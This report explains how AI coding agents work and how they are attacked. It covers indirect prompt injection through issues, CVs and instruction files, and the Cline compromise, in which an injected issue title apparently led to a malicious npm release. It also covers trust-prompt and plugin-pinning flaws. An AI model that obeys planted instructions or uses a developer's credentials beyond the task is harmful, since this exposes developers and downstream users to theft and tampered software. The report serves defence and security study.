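# AI coding agents and cybersecurity: risks to developers, and use by attackers and defenders

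## What a coding agent can read, run and reach

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and use the network to complete a programming task. A developer describes the desired outcome, such as a bug fix, and the agent looks through the project, changes the code, runs the tests and reports back. It often does this on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions.

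A coding agent with a developer's permissions gives attackers a new route to anything that developer can access. These agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Attackers also use frontier models to break into systems, and defenders use them to find and fix weaknesses.

Coding agents emerged as a category in the first half of 2025, according to *Agentic Much?* (2026), and can go from a task description to a complete pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for others to review and merge. Earlier AI coding tools mostly did code completion, suggesting the next few lines as the developer typed, which the developer accepted or ignored. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), which sets out conditions for calling something an agent's runtime software, excludes completion because it suggests a continuation without keeping track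 of a task. An agent's step can take effect before anyone has looked at it, whereas a bad completion did nothing until a person accepted it.

### How many developers use them

In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code led with 39% of developers, followed by GitHub Copilot (21%), OpenAI's Codex (16%) and Cursor (12%).

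Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports lower numbers. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April 2026 poll used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025; among developers alone the share was 40%. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users in the site's larger annual survey worked with coding agents. Differences in dates, question wording and respondents probably explain some of the gap. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, set regional quotas and reweighted its sample to offset the influence of its own customers on the results. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes a limitation of Stack Overflow's annual survey, which is that respondents are volunteers, mostly people who already visit the site.

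Traces that agents leave in public code provide a check on adoption that does not rely on what people report. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for agents' configuration files and for saved changes that name an agent as author or co-author. It found these traces in at least 72% of 12,794 projects created after late August 2025, against 26% of older projects. The method misses agents that leave no trace, and the sample leaves out very small and little-noticed projects. A single configuration file is enough for a project to count, so the 72% figure is weak evidence of how much code the agents wrote.

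There are only self-reports on that point. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers reported that agents fully wrote an average of about 47% of their work code in the previous month, and about 22% of them put the share above 80%. These numbers are rough. Respondents picked ranges, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%.

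### Model, harness, context and tools

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness." The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. For instance, Claude Code is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

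Harnesses differ greatly in their tools and protections, so knowing only that a developer uses a coding agent gives very little information about what limits the model's access to the machine. The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, which runs commands, while Claude Code has 43 tools. The smallest harness limits only the cost and the number of steps. Codex combines policy rules, a second AI model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which limits the files, commands and network addresses a program can reach.

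The context is all the text the model receives at one moment, whoever wrote it. In Claude Code, it includes the conversation so far, file contents, command output, the vendor's standing instructions and notes saved from earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Harnesses rank some of this text. According to Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Codex labels each item in its opening context with one of four roles to signal how much weight the model should give it: system text ranks first, then text from the application's developer, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier replies. These labels guide the model but do not enforce the ranking.

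### One working cycle

A cycle begins when the harness assembles the context and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, such as running the project's tests. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. Bolin notes that one request from a developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

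UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides, breaks down a single step of an agent's work. The model outputs a request to run the tests, but nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts. The harness checks its policy and passes the command to the operating system, which runs the test program with ordinary permissions. The result, two failures and fourteen passes, is then added to the model's context.

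A developer can limit an agent in two ways. Writing "leave the configuration alone" in the conversation makes a change to the configuration less likely, while setting a rule in the harness blocks the change whatever the model outputs. The written request may also stop working during a long session. When the context fills up, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that early instructions can get lost.

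### Who approves each step

Permission rules determine which tool requests the harness runs at once, which it refuses, and which it asks the developer to approve. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and commands, and another mode allows edits but still asks about most commands. In its "auto" mode, a separate model reviews most actions in place of the developer and blocks those it classes as risky, so the developer sees far fewer questions. Anthropic says auto is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in one widely used code editor. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, says many developers run agents with automatic acceptance and minimal oversight, but gives no figure.

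Claude Code takes a snapshot of files before it edits them, so a developer can undo those edits, but no snapshot can reverse an action on a remote database or a live service. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applied only to the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools from outside suppliers had to enforce their own limits.

### Instruction files and extensions

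An instruction file is a project file that a coding agent reads automatically as guidance. It is often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and it typically describes the project's conventions and how to run its tests. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, the file enters the context as a user message at the start of every session. Its text therefore has the same role as the developer's own request, even if somebody else wrote it. Robbes and colleagues found that about 10% of newer projects with agent configuration or guidance files had more than 20 of them.

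An extension is any add-on that gives an agent new tools or instructions. A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, which the harness loads when it seems relevant. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that connects the agent to an outside system, such as a database, a chat service or an issue tracker. A plugin bundles several of these into one installation. Nine of the eleven harnesses in the study by Barbaste and colleagues support skills, and eight support MCP. A local MCP server runs its own code on the developer's machine, so installing one means trusting both that code and the text the server adds to the agent's context.

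### On a developer's machine and in a build pipeline

"If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too," Anthropic tells users of Claude Code. An agent on a developer's machine can therefore reach the project's source code and, unless a rule or sandbox prevents it, much else. Developers' computers usually hold credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a system. These may give access to private code or the company's cloud account, or allow the developer to publish to a package registry, a site from which programmers download ready-made code. Command-line tools commonly save these credentials, so a command that an agent runs can use them without anyone typing a password. Stack Overflow found that only 20% of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, but the saved credentials stay on the machine even when a task doesn't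 need them.

A build pipeline, also called CI/CD, is the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software. An agent in a pipeline starts when an event occurs, such as a new pull request, and works with nobody watching. It may have the organisation's credentials, including those for releasing software or changing live services, but it has no access to the developer's personal files. Everything in a run on GitHub's pipeline service shares one zone of trust by default, and every process on the virtual machine can read the access tokens, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). That was convenient when pipelines ran only fixed scripts, but an agent's next step depends on what it has just read, so GitHub built a separate product that keeps the credentials away from the agent.

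Some vendors also host agents on their own servers, often with a narrower reach. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot cloud agent can push changes to only one branch (a separate line of work within the project) and cannot merge them. Only people with write access to the project can start the agent, and a firewall restricts its internet access.

### A few security terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, and an exploit is the code or action that abuses it. For example, if a malformed date crashes programs that use a date-reading library, the flaw in the library is the vulnerability and sending the date is the exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix.

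A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. Someone who tampers with a date library does not need to attack the programs that use it, because the programs' owners will install the altered version themselves. Coding agents work at both ends of the supply chain, since they install packages written by strangers and edit packages that other people will install.

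### Example: a failing test in a project with outside contributors

Suppose the date library is an open-source project. Last week its maintainers accepted a change from an outside contributor. The change made a test fail, and a user reported the failure in an issue, a public post on the project's page. One of the maintainers asks a coding agent to fix the test. The agent runs on the maintainer's laptop, without a sandbox. It may read and edit project files and run the tests without asking, but it must ask before it runs any other command, installs a package, opens a web page or publishes anything.

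| Text the agent reads | Who could have written it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The maintainer | Start work |
| The harness's standing instructions | The agent's vendor | Load them automatically |
| Descriptions of tools from an MCP server for the issue tracker | The server's maker | Load them automatically; read issues without asking |
| The project's instruction file | Maintainers, or a contributor whose change they accepted | Load it automatically; edit it |
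| Notes from earlier sessions | The model, drawing on whatever those sessions contained | Load and update them automatically |
| The issue and its comments | Anyone with an account on the site | Read them; ask before replying |
| The source code and the tests | Maintainers and outside contributors | Read, edit and run the tests without asking |
| The error output of the test run | Whoever wrote the code, the test data or a package the project uses | Read it automatically |
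| Release notes for a package the project uses | That package's maintainers | Read the installed copy; ask before installing a new version |
| A documentation page on the web | Whoever controls the page | Ask before opening it |

Only the first of these ten texts is certain to be the maintainer's own work. Several others come from people the maintainer has never met, and nobody had to approve the issue or its comments. OWASP lists issues, comments, error output and release notes among the places where an outsider can plant instructions for an agent to follow, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

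The permissions are also broader than they look. Tests are programs, and here they run with access to everything the maintainer's account can reach. Permission to edit files and run the tests without asking is therefore close to permission to run any code, including code from the contributor's change. A human developer who runs the tests also takes the risk of running the contributor's code, but has usually had a chance to read it first.

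The same task can also run in a build pipeline, where the agent starts automatically whenever a test fails on a new pull request. The model then reads the contributor's code and comments before any maintainer has accepted them. Nobody is there to approve actions that would normally need permission, so someone must decide in advance what the harness allows. The agent may also have access to the credentials used to publish the library to all its users. GitHub says it reduces the exposure to untrusted text by withholding from its hosted agent any comments written by people without write access. The text of an issue that a maintainer assigns to the agent still reaches the model, after a filter removes hidden characters.

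## How text written by strangers can steer an agent

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows that text as if its user had written it. The attacker needs no access to the developer's machine or the conversation. In the date-library example, anyone with an account on the site could attempt it by commenting on the issue.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example from recruitment. A company asks a model to judge whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model treats that line as an instruction, even though the company supplied the CV as material to assess.

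### One stream of text

A model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The labels that a harness attaches to the developer's request or to the contents of a file are part of the same sequence. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that nothing structural separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. The model has to infer from wording, position and labels which passages to obey and which to treat only as information.

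To be useful, a coding agent has to follow some of the instructions in the files it reads. Documentation explains how to run the tests, an error message may name a missing setting, and an issue describes what the fix should do, and the maintainer wants the agent to act on all of these. Text planted by an attacker can look much the same. Liu and colleagues note that neutral wording, presented as an ordinary project requirement, can be enough to steer the agent. Often a helpful instruction and an attack differ only in who wrote them and why, and the model may have no reliable information about either.

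A successful injection against a chatbot usually produces a bad answer, which the user can reject. With a coding agent, the harness turns the model's output into commands and file changes. Liu and colleagues tested this on mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Each test combined an ordinary coding task with a tampered instruction file, and the researchers recorded which commands the agent actually ran. Across 314 attack texts, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. Those versions are long out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to today's products. A more durable finding is that the attacker did not have to spell out each step. Given only a general aim, an agent would replace an inefficient first approach with a better one, just as it does when working for its user.

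### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar confusion in SQL injection. Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, such as a box for a name. If the website's software pastes that text straight into its own command, the database runs the attacker's text as part of the command.

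That flaw has a structural fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill them, so the database can only treat that text as a value. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, though safer methods became the default only after a decade of break-ins.

David C argues that there is nowhere in a model to apply such a fix, because the model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and "there is only ever 'next token'." Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan that text for signs of an attack. Each method can make an injection less likely to work, but each tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker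 can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

The NCSC article proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. A coding agent fits this description well because it holds the developer's permissions but acts partly on text from strangers who have none of them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can achieve. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

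This argument is about guarantees. A model without a firm boundary could still resist nearly every attack in practice, and how often models do so has to be measured.

### The three conditions

How much harm an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. Three conditions together make it dangerous:

- the agent has access to private data;
- it reads text that an outsider could have written;
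- it can send data out or take other consequential actions.

The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. He was thinking mainly of data theft, which requires all three conditions. An agent that can act may also do harm with only the last two, for instance by slipping a change into a program that other people will install.

All three conditions hold when the maintainer asks an agent to fix the failing test. The agent can reach the maintainer's private files and saved credentials, and much of what it reads may come from outsiders.

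The agent must ask before it opens a web page or publishes anything, but it may run tests freely. Those tests can make their own network connections, so data can still leave without the agent asking. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness when they removed an agent's direct access to the command line. Attacks could still succeed through code that the agent wrote and the developer later ran in the normal course of work.

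In the build-pipeline version of the task, an outsider can choose when the agent runs as well as what it reads. If the agent also holds the credential for publishing the library, a successful injection could reach every user without the attacker needing access to the maintainer's laptop.

Taking away any one of the conditions limits the damage. The maintainer could run the agent where there are no credentials, or where programs cannot open network connections. Removing the untrusted text is harder, because the contributor's code is what needs fixing. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can comment on the date library's issue but cannot publish a new version, so under this rule an agent that had just read the stranger's comment could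 not publish one either. The report later covers practical protections for developers, and flaws in the harness that let planted text take effect before any approval.

### How well defences hold up

How well a defence performs in a test depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to it. A fixed list of attacks tests the defence against what its designers expected. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works.

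In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a January 2026 review of 78 studies, Maloyan and Namiot catalogued 42 attack techniques and 18 defences. They concluded that most of the defences stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. For six systems that try to detect injections, reported attack success rates ranged from under 3% to under 12%, but adaptive attackers succeeded between 78% and 93% of the time.

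Maloyan and Namiot repeated none of the experiments they reviewed, and they took their rates mainly from three sources, so the 78 studies are not 78 separate confirmations. The review is also inconsistent. Its abstract lists 42 techniques and 18 defences, while its introduction lists 31 and 12. The abstract dates the studies from 2021 to 2026, but the methods section restricts the search to 2024 and 2025. The abstract also gives a success rate above 85% for adaptive attacks, although the rate is lower against two of the six detection systems in the review.

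Some defences in the review look stronger. Maloyan and Namiot cite one training method that cut attack success from 96% to 2%, though this figure would mean more if it came from an adaptive test. They also cite CaMeL, a design that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, but almost a quarter fell outside that guarantee. The review is good evidence that detection systems can look much better in their makers' tests than against a determined attacker, but it is weaker evidence about current coding agents because the studies behind it date from 2025 or earlier.

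Much of this work assumes that the danger is a model mistaking data for an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that outsiders can also mislead an agent about who wrote a text, so that it takes a stranger's comment for a maintainer's, and that most existing defences miss this.

### Success rates in the laboratories' own tests

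AI companies publish safety test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's are the main public source of prompt injection rates. In its February 2026 coverage of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, the technology news site VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers.

That card reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. In June, Anthropic tested coding agents against adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card reporting these tests, the success rate was 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, and 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. The June attacks may well have been harder than the February ones, so the rise from 0% to 2.09% does not show that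 Opus 4.8 was easier to fool than Opus 4.6.

Later system cards report further progress. In July, Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

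Opus 5.5 resists instructions planted in web pages and tool results better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but it is more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into the conversation (Digital Matters, *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection*, 2026). This matters for programmers because they often paste error logs, code snippets and bug reports. The model receives such text as part of the user's message, with no label to show that somebody else wrote it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling of pasted text among the behaviours that differ from Opus 5.

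Attacks may sometimes succeed even when a test measures a success rate of 0%. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. If no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% of similar scenarios. These are also a developer's tests of its own models, so they cover only the attacks that the developer and its contractors thought to try.

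### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try (*p* = 1%), the chance that it works at least once in 100 tries (*k* = 100) is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

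So a success rate means little unless readers know how many attempts were made and what the rate counts. If the 0.41% for coding is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, the formula gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, that chance is 0.41%, which is a far stronger result. For Opus 4.8's 2.09%, the two readings give chances of roughly 99% and 2.09%.

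Real attempts are rarely independent. Two published sets of results can be used to check the formula. One is from Gray Swan's benchmark of "very strong" attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, reported by The Decoder. The other is from the February card's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards.

| Test | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
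|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula comes close at ten attempts but is much too pessimistic at 100 or more, probably because the chance of success varies between scenarios. An attack may work almost every time in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, and repeating an attack that the model reliably detects achieves little. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could come from one scenario in a hundred where the attack always works and ninety-nine where it never does. An attacker facing a randomly chosen scenario would then have a 1% chance of success after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. Putting the average into the formula overstates the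 risk from repeated attempts whenever the chance of success varies between scenarios.

A success rate measured on first attempts can also understate how often attackers eventually succeed, because they may learn from each failure. Outcomes are also correlated across victims. If a thousand developers' agents read the same planted comment, and most of those agents run the same model, the comment may work on nearly all of them or almost none.

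David C points out, however, that attackers will probably have to refine an injection against the live system, and that the resulting failed requests can give defenders an early warning if someone is checking the logs.

Even with those corrections, the February results show that a model's injection rate is close to useless without the setting in which it was measured. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a screen, an injection succeeded by the 200th attempt in most cases, and in 57.1% of cases even with extra safeguards.

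### The Cline compromise of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers can install as a code editor add-on or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to their build pipeline to sort and answer new issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent, which used a Claude model, could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) described this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the pipeline's machine.

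The maintainers had given the job few permissions. It could read the project's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code and had no credentials for publishing Cline. However, it shared temporary storage with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night and did have those credentials. Someone who used the text of an issue to take control of the first job could therefore interfere with the second through the shared storage, and gain the ability to publish software under Cline's name.

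The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. According to his account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), neither that report nor three further attempts to reach Cline over the next five weeks got a substantive reply. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent from its pipeline within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

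While replacing the exposed credentials, the maintainers deleted the wrong one for npm, the main package registry for JavaScript software, and left the exposed one working. They checked a management page that showed no active credentials, but the page did not list this one. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone claiming to hold valid Cline credentials, and passed the warning on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

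On 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours. It also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, without asking the user. The rest of the package was identical to the previous release, and the editor add-ons, which have far more users, were unaffected.

Cline's withdrawn version was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which quotes the blog of the company grith.ai. The number of downloads may differ from the number of developer machines in the headline, because automated systems also download packages. Cline rates the harm as low, saying that OpenClaw is legitimate software that poses no security risk and that nobody accessed user data. The grith.ai blog emphasizes that developers ended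 up with an agent they had not chosen, with full access to their systems. Both accounts can be true, and the intruder could have put something much worse in the same package.

Cline and Khan agree on the flaw, the dates and the failed attempt to replace the credential. The evidence of how the intruder first got in is less direct. Khan saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public, and called the issue-reading agent the most obvious route without claiming certainty. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an independent investigation, traced the first access to a public issue with an injection in its title. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* cautiously describes the attack as something an unknown actor "reportedly" did. These accounts make the planted issue by far the most likely way in, although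 nobody has publicly identified the person behind it.

The case also shows that an average injection rate can be a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular system is. Cline's pipeline used Claude Opus 4.5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 4.7% of single injection attempts against that model succeeded, but when Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, the model followed the planted text every time.

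Cline has since dropped the issue-reading agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Its publishing jobs no longer use the shared storage, and it has replaced the long-lived npm credential with a method that ties each release to a specific run of the pipeline. After revoking a credential, the maintainers now test whether it still works.

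## Flaws in agent products and their extensions

Attackers can sometimes run their code without fooling the model. The harness, the code editor and the extension marketplace all rely on rules about whom to trust, and a mistake in any of them can let an attacker's code run before the model has read anything. The security company AISLE found a flaw of this kind, which did not involve the model, in the code editors Cursor, VS Code and Google's Antigravity. If a developer clicked a malicious link in the description of a saved change, the editor ran the attacker's commands without warning. All three makers have fixed the flaw.

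These decisions come up mainly when a developer opens a project, when the software loads the project's settings, and when it installs or updates an extension.

### Opening a project in Claude Code

Teams often keep an agent's settings inside the project so that everyone who downloads it gets the same configuration. In Claude Code, those settings can include commands that run automatically at certain moments and MCP servers for the agent to start. An outside contributor to the date library could change what runs on every maintainer's machine if someone accepted the change. Claude Code's main protection is a prompt asking whether the user trusts the project.

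In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws in this arrangement that their employer, the security company Check Point, reported to Anthropic during 2025.

| Reported | What went wrong | What an attacker could have gained | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Once the user trusted a project, commands in its settings ran without separate approval | Control of the developer's account on the machine | 26 August: a more explicit warning |
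| 3 September (CVE-2025-59536) | A project's settings could approve its own MCP servers, which started before the user answered the prompt | Control of the developer's account on the machine | 22 September: no server starts before the user approves |
| 28 October (CVE-2026-21852) | A project's settings could redirect Claude Code's traffic to another server before the user answered | The developer's API key, which identifies a paying customer to Anthropic | 28 December: no traffic before the user accepts |

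A flaw in Claude Code, listed in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-59536, let a project start a program before the user answered the trust prompt, so the answer made no difference. When Check Point tested the flaw, its harmless demonstration program opened on top of the unanswered prompt. Claude Code was designed on the assumption that a project's settings reflected the wishes of the user's own team, so those settings could approve the project. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw, and users with automatic updates received the fix.

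An attacker who stole an API key could have done damage beyond one laptop, because colleagues who share a workspace on Anthropic's platform also share its file storage, and any of their API keys gives access to it. The attacker could have read, deleted or added files there, and run up charges.

Check Point demonstrated these flaws in its own tests. MITRE listed no exploitation of CVE-2025-59536 in October 2025, and OffSeq's tracking page, *Caught in the Hook*, still listed none on 5 November 2026. This is only modestly reassuring, because the commands ran in the background of a session that looked normal, so a victim would have had little to report.

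### Editors that trusted their own features

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities, collectively named IDEsaster, in AI code editors and coding assistants. According to The Hacker News (2025), they affected Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, JetBrains' Junie and Cline, among others. Every AI editor Marzouk tested was vulnerable, and 24 of the flaws received CVE numbers.

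These attacks begin with prompt injection and do their damage through editor features that are older than the agents. An editor may automatically look up a web address mentioned in a file, or start a helper program named in its settings. Both features were reasonable when only the developer changed those files. Once agents could change them too, an attacker who steered an agent could use the web lookup to send private data out, or change the settings to run a program of the attacker's choice. Agents could often edit files inside the project without asking, so an attack might never need the developer's approval.

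Marzouk argued that the makers had left the editor itself out of their security planning and treated its features as safe because they had existed for years. Anthropic addressed the problems in Claude Code with a security warning. The general advice to makers was to give an agent's tools as little access as possible and to run commands in a sandbox, though sandboxes also have limits.

Attackers could exploit CVE-2025-61260, a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that became public around the same time, without prompt injection. Codex started the MCP servers listed in a project's configuration without the user's approval, much as Claude Code had.

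The IDEsaster flaws were also research findings. *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that by mid-December 2025 there had been a few real exploits of AI coding tools but no wide-scale attack. However, the security company CrowdStrike had seen several groups exploit a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install malware.

### What a user accepts by trusting a project

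Since the fix for CVE-2025-59536, Claude Code has waited for the user's answer before starting a project's servers. The dispute is now over what that answer authorizes. In May 2026, Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reported that a project could still approve its own servers in its settings. Those servers started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, and they had access to files far outside the project.

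Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to resist. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's whole configuration, so code that runs afterwards is the product working as designed. CVE-2025-59536 counted as a vulnerability because code ran before the user had consented. One practical argument for this position is that a developer who trusts a project will probably run its tests soon anyway, which carries much the same risk. Another is that extra prompts would add to those that developers already click through.

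Adversa AI, a security company, accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but disputes that users know what they are accepting. The prompt asks whether the user created or trusts the project. A reasonable person could take this as a question about the project's code, without realising that answering yes also starts programs that can read the rest of the machine. Earlier versions of Claude Code warned about such programs and offered to open the project without them. Version 2.1 removed the warning and the option. The removed warning appears to be the one Anthropic added after Check Point's first report. If so, the redesigned prompt undid part of a security fix.

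Anthropic's competitors made similar choices. In Adversa AI's tests, the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot all showed a prompt with acceptance selected by default, and started a project's servers once the user accepted. Gemini's prompt named the servers, and Cursor's warned about servers without naming them. The prompts in Claude Code and Copilot neither named servers nor warned about them.

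Gemini's prompt shows that vendors can tell users more. It is less clear that the extra information would change many users' answers, since a malicious server can have an ordinary name. Adversa AI also points out that Claude Code's warnings are inconsistent. If a project tries to switch off permission checks, the user gets a separate red warning with refusal preselected, but there is no such warning if a project starts an unknown program. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence.

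The same disagreement arose over a helper program that supplies Claude Code with login details. Phoenix Security showed that an attacker could use the helper to run commands. Anthropic answered that the helper works as intended, like a feature in the version-control program Git. Phoenix Security replied that the comparison supported its own argument.

It is hardest to argue that users consented when the agent runs in a build pipeline. Adversa AI found that Claude Code skips the trust prompt when it runs unattended, so a stranger's pull request could start a server with access to the pipeline's credentials. The maintainers made their choice when they set up the pipeline, before that pull request existed. Google has gone further to address this. After researchers bypassed Gemini's limits on what it may run, Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed what Gemini trusts in unattended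 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, which covers the 2026 Black Hat security conference.

### Plugin updates that went unchecked

An update can make a plugin harmful after it has passed review. To prevent this, marketplaces "pin" a plugin to one reviewed version, using a code unique to that version. Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the company Air Security published on 17 September 2026, defeated this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini's command-line agent.

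*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the repository where a plugin's code is stored could substitute different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. The substituted code could then run on the developer's machine. A short fix is to have the agent compare the installed code with the pinned version and stop if they differ.

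Anthropic fixed the flaw with Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it with Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google said it would not fix the Gemini tool because the company was retiring it.

News reports described the flaw as "zero-click", meaning that the victim does not have to do anything. According to Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), this is true only if automatic updates are on. The attacker must also control the repository of a plugin that the victim uses, either as its author or by taking over the author's account. Air, which presented Plugin4Shell as a research finding, is a start-up focused on protecting companies' agents, according to Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026). Its commercial interest is a reason to treat its account of the danger with care, but two vendors'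 patches confirm that the flaw was real.

A stranger can also take control of a repository that its owner has abandoned. Some marketplaces only list skills and fetch the files from GitHub at installation. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned repositories whose names anyone could have claimed. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads, although the median was 25. The researchers reserved the names to keep attackers out and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies of the files.

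### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

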